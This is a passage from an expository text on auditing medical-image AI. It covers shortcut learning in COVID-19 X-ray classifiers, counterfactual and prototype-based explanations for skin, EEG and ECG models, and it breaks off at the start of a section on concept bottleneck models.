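Many of the earlier groups had combined one collection of COVID-19 X-rays with another from patients without the disease. A model could then use any consistent difference between the collections, such as the lettering on the films, as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this problem in Dataset I. Its positive X-rays came from GitHub-COVID, which gathers images from journal figures and websites, and nearly all its negative ones came from the NIH's ChestX-ray14. The X-rays in Dataset II all came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negative ones still came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups were taken over different periods. The team later added Dataset III, in which the same hospitals supplied both positive and negative X-rays over the same period.

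They trained DenseNet-121 on each dataset, then tested it on new X-rays from the same sources and on X-rays from elsewhere. These results come from DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), which includes a later version of the study.

| Training data | X-rays | COVID-19 positive | AUROC, same sources | AUROC, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,528 | 312 | 0.992 | 0.76 (on Dataset II) |
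| Dataset II | 97,866 | 1,596 | 0.995 | 0.70 (on Dataset I) |
| Dataset III | 4,682 | 1,596 | 0.79 | 0.80 (on Dataset I) |

The first network lost about half its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, when tested on X-rays from other sources. The network trained on Dataset III did better on Dataset I than the one trained on Dataset II, although it had about a twentieth as many training images. The Dataset II network scored higher when each was tested on X-rays from its own training sources, so someone comparing only those scores would have chosen the worse network.

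A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a network used shortcuts, so the team tested other explanations. One was the network's design, but nine other designs, including some built specifically for COVID-19, also did much worse elsewhere. Another was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Journal figures probably tend to show visibly diseased lungs, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop remained when the team counted only the Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

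### What the heat maps marked

The team drew heat maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using a single blank one. The baselines were X-rays from patients without COVID-19.

Some maps marked the lungs, where signs of the disease appear. Others marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, or the arrows that journals had printed on their figures. The maps also marked the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the edges of the image. On one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

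These heat maps could have made a sound network appear to rely on shortcuts. DeGrave describes a removal test, on 100 X-rays, of whether the maps were faithful to the network, but the reported result is the opposite of the predicted one, possibly because of a wording error. The team's experiments with altered X-rays provide better evidence.

### How a counterfactual image is made

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* defines a counterfactual image, for eye scans, as a real image with minimal, realistic and meaningful changes that reverse the classifier's answer. A heat map can show that the corner of an X-ray mattered, while a counterfactual image can show a letter disappearing from that corner. A counterfactual image can also show changes to the whole image, such as brightness, which have no one location for a heat map to mark.

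DeGrave and colleagues used CycleGAN, a method that trains four networks together. One generator, *G*, turns negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and another, *F*, does the reverse. Two further networks, called discriminators, try to tell the generated images from real ones. For *G* and its discriminator *D*, the training score is

$$L_{GAN} = E[\log D(Y)] + E[\log(1 - D(G(X)))]$$

Here *X* is a real negative X-ray, *Y* is a real positive one, and *E* is the average over the collection. *D* estimates the probability that an image is a real positive X-ray. Training adjusts *D* to raise the score and *G* to lower it, so the generated images become harder to tell from real ones.

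This score alone would let *G* replace the patient with somebody else. A second score therefore measures how much an image changes when it goes through both generators and back to its original class:

$$L_{cyc} = E\bigl[\lVert F(G(X)) - X \rVert_1\bigr] + E\bigl[\lVert G(F(Y)) - Y \rVert_1\bigr]$$

The double bars add up the differences between pixels. Keeping this score low encourages the generators to preserve the patient's anatomy.

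The trained generators made the lungs whiter or darker, which matches real signs of COVID-19. They also often added or removed text markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

CycleGAN learns from the two collections without using the classifier, so its images show how the collections differ but not which differences the classifier relies on. When the team gave the generated images to their classifiers, the images would "typically fool those networks", DeGrave told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The combined changes were thus usually enough to reverse the diagnosis. But the generators had altered the lungs and the markers at the same time, so this test could not show how much each contributed.

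### Changing one feature at a time

The team then edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and on another negative X-ray they copied the shoulders to the top corners, the usual position of shoulders in positive X-rays. The table shows the probabilities of COVID-19, calculated from the published log-odds.

| Change | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
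|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray given the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive X-ray given the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | Over 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

Pasting any patch into an X-ray makes it unlike the images the network was trained on, so the team repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The markers and shoulders changed the output significantly more than the random patches did, and this was also true when the team tried each edit on 20 randomly chosen X-rays. This is good evidence that the networks used these features, and it doesn't depend on whether the heat maps were faithful.

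Removing one shortcut may not help much. The team cropped every X-ray to its central 75%, which cut off the markers, and retrained the networks, but their accuracy on X-rays from elsewhere did not improve. DeGrave suggests that the networks switched to other shortcuts. A casual viewer may not be able to see some of these. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, another public dataset. It found no such shortcuts in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

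Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. In both of the original datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and the datasets also shared some differences in how patients were positioned. Networks of the same design could identify a patient's sex in X-rays from other hospitals with an AUROC above 0.95. A COVID-19 network that used sex or positioning might therefore keep part of its accuracy elsewhere without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This inference seems reasonable, but they didn't measure the share directly.

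### Why earlier heat maps had missed the problem

Several of the earlier COVID-19 papers had included heat maps, most often from Grad-CAM, but for only one to three X-rays, and had reported no shortcuts. If a marker stood out on 20% of a network's maps, the chance of its standing out on none of three randomly chosen maps would be 51% (0.8³). With 20 maps, the chance would fall to about 1%.

DeGrave and colleagues examined many maps, but they also suspected a specific feature, which they could look for and then swap. They suspected it because they knew that the positive and negative X-rays came from different places, and that an earlier study had found a pneumonia network relying on text. They already knew from the outside test set that something was wrong, and they could test the networks freely because they had trained them.

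The auditors had to train their own versions of the models because, as Physics World reports, researchers had published instructions for building their models but not the models. The audit therefore tested reconstructions, not the originals. It shows that the common way of building these models produced bad ones, which makes it likely that the originals were bad too.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

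A hospital may not know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help then. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. Among X-rays of children's hands, for example, they tagged only those of children who had not reached puberty. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

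To confirm that a model relied on the tag, the researchers added the tag to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer changed to "pre-puberty". They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as clean only if the rate stayed below 10% for every shortcut and class.

The researchers then compared heat maps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the scores for the hand X-rays with the tag.

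| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged X-rays, with an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged X-rays, with an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that heat maps can reveal a visible shortcut if someone submits an image that contains it. But the values in the second row are not much lower, even though the clean model does not rely on the tag. A heat map that marks a hospital tag is therefore a reason to swap or remove the tag, as DeGrave's team did, but it does not prove that the model uses the tag.

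The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged X-rays. With guided backpropagation, the shortcut model's maps look much like the clean model's. The other methods' maps differ more, so the results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that none of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. But a hospital has no clean model for comparison. Even if it had one, a difference would not point to the tag, since two training runs of the same network can produce quite different maps, as Arun and colleagues found.

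All the heat-map methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. This matters for COVID-19 models because the sharpness shortcut in COVIDx is a similar feature.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user has chosen. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and raised fewer false alarms than heat maps, but it too missed the blur. A third approach, which ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction, was useful only if the user already knew which images to submit.

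Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a model that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. About half the participants had trained a model before, but they were judging a dog-breed classifier, so the results are weak evidence of how radiologists would judge X-ray models.

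*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation. But a person may not notice or understand a measurable difference between explanations. In the additive pneumonia model, by contrast, a reader can come across a strange curve, such as the one for asthma, without suspecting a problem beforehand.

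### Five skin-lesion classifiers and two dermatologists

DeGrave's group later audited five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions that resemble it. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), and the thesis describes the work in detail.

This time the team trained the image generators against the classifiers themselves, using ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. For each photograph, a generator produced one version that the classifier rated benign and another that it rated malignant, while keeping both realistic and close to the original. The team modified the method so that it would change only features that affected the classifier's output.

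After removing failed and visibly distorted images, two dermatologists independently examined thousands of the generated images in random order, without knowing which image in each pair the classifier had rated malignant. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. Their descriptions turned the images into findings that other doctors could understand.

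The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs for every classifier. Darker pigment usually made a malignant rating more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. The classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a lesion. But some relied on the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots and an overall pink tint that probably reflects lighting or camera settings.

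The team tested the effect of pinkness by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. DeepDerm, a copy of a well-known academic classifier, rated pinker images as more benign, while the app Scanoma rated them as more malignant. Both results matched the dermatologists' notes. The team could not test most of the other findings as cleanly, because no available tool could reliably add a feature such as an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. Those findings depend more on the generator working as intended.

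The audit can also miss features that the classifier uses, because the generators may rarely produce some changes, such as a larger lesion, and dermatologists may fail to notice or name others. It doesn't show how features interact, and it gives little information about rare ones such as stitches. The two dermatologists generally agreed on the direction of an effect but not on how often a feature appeared, so the frequencies are only a rough guide to importance.

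For one classifier, the malignant versions sometimes had darker skin around the lesion. The classifier might be responding to skin tone, or only to poor lighting. The difference could matter a great deal to patients, but further tests with image brightness did not settle the question.

The method also requires access to the model's internals. The team extracted Scanoma's network from its Android installation file, but the developers of some other prominent systems declined to provide their models.

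### What an audit can establish

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from a model's reliability, which is how well the model's predictions match real outcomes. They argue that even if both were perfect, this would not show that the model works the way the disease does.

The heat maps for the COVID-19 networks highlighted text markers in the same way as cloudy lungs, and didn't show that relying on the markers was a mistake. The researchers recognised the mistake because they knew where the X-rays came from and what radiologists look for.

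Their second example is a shortcut that holds at every hospital where anyone can test the model, as patient positioning might. A model that uses positioning would then make the same predictions on all the available data as one that detects disease, so more testing of the same kind could not tell them apart. Researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. If the data contain none, they have to create one by editing an image, or find a hospital that positions everyone identically. This is a good reason for audits like DeGrave's, in which moving the shoulders exposed a dependence that accuracy at a second hospital might have concealed.

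Oh and Jin's third example is a model that is right about every patient but whose calculations don't match how the disease works. That is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn about the disease from the model. It matters less to a hospital that only wants a correct diagnosis, and Oh and Jin accept that reliability can be enough for prediction.

An audit is therefore better at finding shortcuts than at ruling them out. The marker swaps showed that the COVID-19 networks used irrelevant information, but an audit that finds no shortcut may have missed one that nobody thought to test. Audits can also suggest new medical ideas, which need separate evidence. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models*, which applies a similar method to eye photographs and chest X-rays, a panel of experts treats the features found as hypotheses for future research.

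### Auditing a model and explaining one patient's result

Researchers audit a model to learn what it tends to rely on. They can examine hundreds of images, tolerate some misleading heat maps and run experiments to check the patterns that remain. A doctor cannot do this when using a single map to justify one patient's diagnosis. DeGrave says that the skin-lesion method does not directly apply to such decisions, and that further studies would be needed to show whether the generated images help doctors verify individual results.

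Even when a model is known to use a shortcut, a particular diagnosis may not depend on it. In the marker experiment, the positive X-ray still had a 98.8% predicted probability of COVID-19 after the swap, while the negative X-ray's probability rose from almost zero to 50%. A doctor could not have predicted this difference from heat maps that highlighted the markers on both X-rays. If the software accepted edited images, the doctor could cover the marker and run the X-ray again, but the score might stay high because of another shortcut.

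## An EEG classifier that explains by comparison with past cases

DeGrave's group had to train separate image generators to find out what the skin-lesion classifiers it studied relied on. A prototype network is supposed to provide this information as part of its normal output. It stores training examples, called prototypes, and measures how similar a new case is to each one. It then computes the diagnosis from those similarities, so a doctor can see the examples the model used.

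ProtoPMed-EEG is a prototype network for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe how they built and tested it for intensive care. Rudin is a senior author, and the model puts her case for interpretable models into practice. About 20% of severely ill patients monitored with EEG because of an altered mental state have seizures, and every further hour of seizures raises the risk of permanent disability or death.

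The model sorts recordings into six classes. One is seizure, and two are periodic discharges, which are waves that repeat at regular intervals on one side of the brain (LPDs) or both (GPDs). Two more are slow rhythmic waves on one side (LRDA) or both (GRDA), and the last, "other", covers everything else. These patterns are hard to tell apart. On average, two raters who labelled the same recording agreed only 52% of the time.

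### From a recording to a diagnosis

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, the preprint of the same study, give the full computation. It has five steps:

1. The encoder takes a 50-second recording in five pieces and turns each piece into 255 numbers, which makes a list of 1,275.
2. The model compares this list with 45 stored lists, each of which the encoder produced from a real training recording. The similarity depends on the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space.
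3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight for each class. A prototype of an LPD, for example, normally raises the LPD score and lowers the others.
4. It adds up the results to get one score per class.
5. It converts the six scores into probabilities.

In symbols,

$$s_j = a\,\frac{z \cdot p_j}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert p_j\rVert}, \qquad S_c = \sum_{j=1}^{45} w_{jc}\,s_j, \qquad P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

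Here *z* is the new recording's list, *p*ⱼ is prototype *j*, *w*ⱼ꜀ is its weight for class *c*, *P*꜀ is the probability of that class, and the constant *a* is 64. The fraction in the first formula is the cosine of the angle between *z* and *p*ⱼ. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Thirty of the prototypes each represent a single class, with five per class. The other 15 represent recordings that fall between two classes, with one prototype for each possible pair. The team included these 15 because many neurologists suspect that seizures and seizure-like patterns lie on a continuum.

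At the start of training, each prototype is a list of numbers that matches no patient. The training program repeatedly replaces each prototype with the encoder's output for the most similar real recording, then readjusts the class weights. Because of this replacement, a prototype can be displayed as an actual EEG. Only 10,641 recordings, each with at least 20 expert votes, could become prototypes.

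The paper includes a screenshot of one case, which the model labelled an LPD with a probability of 97%. The screen displays the three most relevant prototypes with these numbers:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for LPD | Contribution to the LPD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |
| **Total** | | | **1.143** |

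The third prototype resembles the new recording least but contributes most, because its weight is larger. A doctor who looked only at the similarities would get the order of importance wrong.

The three rows are not enough to reproduce the 97%, because the LPD score also includes the other 42 prototypes and the probability depends on the scores for the other five classes. The displayed similarities also appear to leave out the factor of 64. If two classes differ by 0.1 on the displayed scale, the last step would make one 1.1 times as likely as the other without the factor, but about 600 times as likely with it.

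The case was also less clear than the three prototypes suggest. Of 21 expert votes on the recording, ten were for LPD and eight for seizure, while nearly all the votes on the prototypes were for LPD. A doctor comparing the new recording with these examples might conclude that it is a textbook LPD. The screen shows the expert votes only because the recording comes from the test set, and a new patient's recording would have none.

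### Accuracy at two hospitals

The data were 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. The labels came from 124 raters, and the team treated the majority vote as the correct answer. No patient was in both the training and the test data. The team compared its model with SPaRCNet, a black-box network it had helped to develop.

The table gives the AUROC of both models for each class. The last column, taken from the preprint, shows how often ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher AUROC across many random samples of patients from the test set.

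| Class | ProtoPMed-EEG | SPaRCNet | Patient samples in which ProtoPMed-EEG did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 | 70% |
| LPD | 0.93 | 0.90 | 96% |
| GPD | 0.96 | 0.94 | 77% |
| LRDA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 60% |
| GRDA | 0.93 | 0.92 | 88% |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 | 62% |
| Weighted average | 0.91 | 0.89 | 77% |

Barnett and colleagues describe the improvement over SPaRCNet as highly significant, even when they resample by patient. The last column doesn't support the claim about resampling by patient, because their model leads in only 77% of those samples, well short of the usual standard of about 95%. Sampling patients is the fairer test because the 35,740 test recordings came from only 761 patients, about 47 each, and recordings from the same patient tend to be alike.

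The two models differ in more than interpretability. ProtoPMed-EEG started from SPaRCNet's trained weights and was trained further, and it uses 50 seconds of EEG, whereas SPaRCNet was designed for 10. The results are good evidence that the prototypes cause little or no loss of accuracy, which is what Rudin's argument requires, but weak evidence that they improve it.

Seizures remain difficult for both models. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.25 for ProtoPMed-EEG and 0.19 for SPaRCNet. This measure is roughly the share of flagged recordings that are seizures, averaged over different alarm thresholds. Seizures were rare in the data, so even a model that ranks recordings well produces many false alarms.

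For an outside test, ten experts labelled 1,500 recordings from 327 patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85. The paper says that performance held up despite a large shift in the mix of classes, with "other" making up 60% of the new recordings and 22% of the original ones. But according to the preprint, the team resampled the new recordings to match the original mix before computing the result. The 0.85 therefore measures the model's performance on another hospital's patients and raters, but not on a different mix of classes.

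### What the user study measured

Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people to try the model, and eight completed the study. The eight included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, none of whom were EEG experts. Each person classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. Three had the AI in the first round and five in the second.

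Average accuracy was 47% without the AI and 71% with it. Everyone did better with it, by 11 to 39 percentage points. Practice doesn't explain the result, because the three people who had the AI first also did better with it, by an average of 20 points, compared with 27 for the others.

The gain is large, but the study does not show that the prototypes caused it. The AI added both a similar prototype and a bar chart of the model's probabilities to the screen, and no group saw the bar chart without the prototype. Someone who ignored the prototype and always chose the tallest bar might have improved just as much. The users' comments do not settle which feature helped. One said it was useful to have the probabilities, and another said the AI struggled most with finding a comparable EEG. A prediction-only group, which some later trials of medical AI have included, would have answered the question.

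It would also help to know how accurate the model was on the same 100 recordings. If it scored above 71%, the users would have done better by copying its answers every time.

The study screen was simpler than the full interface. It showed one prototype without its similarity or weight, so the study didn't test whether people can use the calculation. The team also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, with equal numbers from each class. In intensive care units, seizures are rarer than in the study and many recordings are ambiguous. The in-between prototypes are meant for those ambiguous recordings.

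### What "perfect fidelity" covers

Barnett and colleagues write that the model's explanations have "perfect fidelity" to its decision process. This is correct for the last steps, because anyone with the 45 similarities and the 270 class weights can redo the sum and get the model's answer. They don't have to hide part of the recording or retrain anything, as they would to test a heat map.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability is "limited to the final steps of the model", which exclude the encoder, and that a clinician must still infer how the model weighs features such as amplitude and the distance between peaks when it compares recordings. A reader can confirm from the screenshot that 0.911 × 0.430 is 0.392, but cannot find out why the similarity was 0.911. The new recording may resemble the prototype in the shape of its waves, in their frequency, or in a property of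 the equipment that no neurologist would consider.

Sokol and Vogt's linear model has a worse version of this problem, because its readable coefficients apply to meaningless encoder outputs. Each weight in the EEG classifier at least belongs to a recording that a doctor can examine.

The interface also includes a two-dimensional map that is not perfectly faithful to the model, for a different reason. It plots each recording as a dot so that a doctor can see which other recordings lie nearby. The model compares lists of 1,275 numbers, and a flat map cannot preserve all the distances between them. Two dots may therefore be close even though the model does not treat the recordings as especially similar.

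Barnett and colleagues also take the map as evidence about the brain. The classes form arms joined by threads of intermediate recordings, which they interpret as support for the continuum hypothesis. The pattern reappeared when they retrained the model from different random starting points, so it is probably not an accident of training. But the map isn't an independent test of whether a continuum exists, because it shows how the network arranges recordings, and the team built that network on the assumption of a continuum by giving it a prototype between every pair of classes.

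### The same prototypes with different diagnoses

Displaying only a few prototypes creates a problem even if the encoder works perfectly. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary model that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The model has five prototypes and displays only the one most similar to the input.

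| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor score** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Royal score** | | | **115** | **115** |

For both images, the display would show a royal beak with a similarity of 8. Yet the model classifies the first bird as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor. The display is accurate, but it does not explain the classifications.

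The remedy that Soria and colleagues propose is to keep adding prototypes until the displayed ones guarantee the prediction. An explanation counts as sufficient if every input that fits it gets the same label:

$$\forall x:\quad \phi_E(f(x), f(v)) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

Here *v* is the case in question, *f* is the encoder, *κ* gives the predicted class, and *c* is the prediction for *v*. The condition *φ*ᴱ holds for any input *x* whose similarities to the displayed prototypes match those of *v* and whose similarities to the other prototypes are no higher than the lowest displayed similarity.

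If the display for the first penguin includes only the royal beak, each of the other four similarities could be anything from 0 to 8. The worst case for "royal" sets the three prototypes that favour emperor to 8 and the royal crest to 0. Emperor then scores 216 and royal 120, so the explanation is not sufficient. Adding the next prototype, the neck patch at 3, limits the remaining similarities to 3 or less. In the new worst case, emperor scores 81 and royal 95. Royal now scores higher whatever the hidden similarities are, so two prototypes are sufficient.

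Real networks need many more prototypes. ProtoPNet, the 2019 model that popularised this approach, compares parts of an image with parts of training images and typically displays about ten prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained versions of it on seven image collections and calculated how many prototypes a guarantee would take. Handwritten digits needed about nine on average, while correctly classified cars needed 12, pets 68 and birds 217. They conclude that nearly all the usual explanations from these models are misleading in this sense, and that explanations this long are of little use to people.

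Wrong predictions had longer explanations than correct ones, for example 141 prototypes instead of 12 for cars. A long explanation might therefore be a sign that a prediction is unreliable, but this would have to be tested on patients before a hospital could rely on it.

ProtoPMed-EEG has only 45 prototypes, far fewer than the 2,000 the bird model started with. Its software could list all of them for an auditor, or run a check like this one and warn the doctor when three prototypes are not enough. Such a warning could have been useful in the screenshot, where the experts were split between LPD and seizure.

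### What the encoder treats as similar

The formal guarantee covers only the steps after the encoder's output, so it does not show whether cases the encoder represents as similar would seem similar to a doctor. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether ProtoPNet's measure of similarity matches human judgement, using photographs of birds, in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*

In their first experiment, they picked a photograph in which the model had correctly matched a bird's head to a head prototype. They then computed a pattern of noise to move the match elsewhere, without changing any pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. The altered photograph looked the same to a person, and the model still named the right species. But it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before.

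Someone has to design such noise deliberately, so it is unlikely to turn up in a hospital. The second experiment is more realistic. The team applied heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces, to the training photographs of half the species. The model then found strong, sensible-looking matches in compressed test photographs of those species. When the team gave it the uncompressed versions, which look almost identical, the similarities dropped sharply.

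The network had learned to use the compression as a shortcut, much as the COVID-19 networks used text markers. A heat map that highlights a text marker can make a viewer suspicious, but this display showed one bird's wing beside another, with no sign that traces of compression had contributed to the match.

Hoffmann and colleagues warn that medical images may be more vulnerable, because they come from different machines and errors are harder to notice than with birds. They suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound could have similar effects, but didn't test this. They found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat, and they do not reject prototype networks.

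A hospital could adapt the second experiment to an EEG model even if it had no access to the encoder. It could filter out electrical interference that doesn't affect how a neurologist reads the recording, and see whether the similarities change.

Barnett and colleagues also tested their encoder by finding the ten recordings it placed nearest to each test recording and counting how many had the same majority label. The average was 71%, compared with 65% for SPaRCNet. For seizures it was only 31%, partly because seizures were rare. The test measures only whether nearby recordings share a label, so an encoder that grouped them by a shortcut would also score well.

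### Where the match is

ProtoPNet draws a box around the part of the image that matched the prototype. As with Grad-CAM, pixels outside the marked area can affect the result, so the box can be misleading. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tested this by leaving everything inside the box untouched and altering the rest of the photograph to weaken the match as much as possible. If the match depended only on what was inside the box, the strength of the match would not change.

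Tampering with bird photographs weakened ProtoPNet's strongest match by 24% on average and lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. Because the tampering was deliberate, ordinary changes in the background would probably have less effect.

The problem seems fixable. Sacha and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the images masked and penalised it when hiding everything outside the box changed a match. The same tampering then weakened the match by less than 2%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 76%.

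IAIA-BL, a mammography model that Barnett, Rudin and colleagues published in 2021, classifies breast masses by comparing parts of a mammogram with stored parts of earlier ones, called prototypes. Radiologists marked the relevant areas on some of the training images, and training penalised the model when a prototype responded outside those marks. This discourages the model from matching healthy tissue or other irrelevant parts of the image.

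The model uses the matches to make its diagnosis, so guiding them changes the model itself as well as the picture shown with the diagnosis. But the marks only control the location of a match. A prototype may respond to the right mass because of its spiky edge, its brightness or the grain of the image, and the box looks the same in each case.

ProtoPMed-EEG avoids misplaced boxes because its prototypes are whole recordings, but this also means it doesn't show which waves or electrodes made two recordings similar. A doctor has to compare them by eye. For each recording, the full interface shows the traces for only 10 of the 50 seconds that the model used, along with a chart of the signal's frequencies over 10 minutes.

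*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) describes ProtoEEG-kNN, a later model from an overlapping team, which gives more detailed explanations. It detects the brief abnormal discharges between seizures that are a sign of epilepsy. The model compares recordings one electrode channel at a time, so a reader can see which channels mattered most. It also adds simple measurements, such as the range and variance of the signal, to the encoder's output, so part of the similarity comes from quantities with a known meaning. Tang and colleagues report that experts preferred its explanations to those of existing methods, but one of the conference's reviewers noted that the scores from the four neurologists who rated it were still quite low.

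### Whether the prototypes are good examples

Researchers have recently begun to test prototypes more systematically. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) assembled 22 measures, 13 of them new, for comparing prototype networks on photographs. They cite earlier findings that people have trouble guessing a model's prediction from its prototypes, partly because of confirmation bias. They do not yet consider such models reliable enough to assist with decisions.

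With artificial images, researchers can check prototypes against a known answer. In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) generated simple shapes that resemble lung nodules. They chose values for six features, such as roundness and spiculation (spikes at the edge), and used a fixed rule to determine the diagnosis from those features. They then trained two models that display a separate prototype for each feature.

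On 500 test images, the displayed prototype had the right value for its feature between 86% and 100% of the time, depending on the feature and the model. The scoring was lenient because, for most features, a value one point off on a five-point scale counted as correct. When the researchers computed the diagnosis from the displayed prototypes instead of the image, it was right in about 98% of cases by the same standard.

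Good prototypes did not guarantee that the models had learned to use roundness correctly. Roundness was supposed to raise or lower the score depending on whether the nodule had an internal structure. In a separate test, all the models followed this rule when the structure was absent but not when it was present. A radiologist could have looked at a well-chosen example of a round nodule without learning that the model misused roundness.

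The most recent human study concerns electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of learning prototypes. The usual method learns them from ECGs labelled with diagnoses. ProtoSSL first learns recurring patterns from unlabelled ECGs, then assigns them to diagnoses.

Seven final-year medical students rated prototypes for 20 test ECGs covering four diagnoses, without knowing which method had produced them.

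| Share of ratings that were "good" | ProtoSSL | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| The prototype is a convincing match for the test ECG | 82.9% | 67.9% |

The reported p-value for both comparisons, 0.0156, is the lowest the statistical test can give with seven people, so all seven favoured ProtoSSL on both questions. Although its prototypes were more convincing, the version of ProtoSSL in the study was less accurate on the same collection of ECGs, with an AUROC of 0.881 compared with 0.900 for the usual method. Song and colleagues suggest that training on diagnoses may favour patterns that help with classification but people don't recognise as typical.

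If so, choosing prototypes that doctors like could mean choosing a model that is slightly worse at diagnosis. The ratings measure plausibility, and a convincing match may still depend on something in the ECG that the students did not notice. The study also included only cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, so it could not test whether prototypes look wrong when the diagnosis is wrong, which is what would help a doctor most.

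## Knee, breast and lung models that reason through clinical findings

Unlike ProtoPMed-EEG, a concept bottleneck model names the features behind its diagnosis. It first predicts clinical findings that experts listed in advance, such as a bone spur or a spiky margin, and then computes the diagnosis from those predictions alone. XpertXAI, the lung-cancer model that displayed "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum", works this way. If the software allows it, a doctor can correct a wrong finding and get a new diagnosis. This assumes that the model's score for each finding actually measures that finding.

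### Three ways to train the model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and gave it its current form. An image network *g* turns an image *x* into one score per finding, and a much smaller model *f* turns the scores into a diagnosis, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Training requires images for which experts have recorded both the findings and the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compared three methods:

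- **Independent training** fits *g* to predict the experts' findings from the images, and separately fits *f* to predict the diagnosis from the experts' findings. *f* receives *g*'s scores only once the model is in use.
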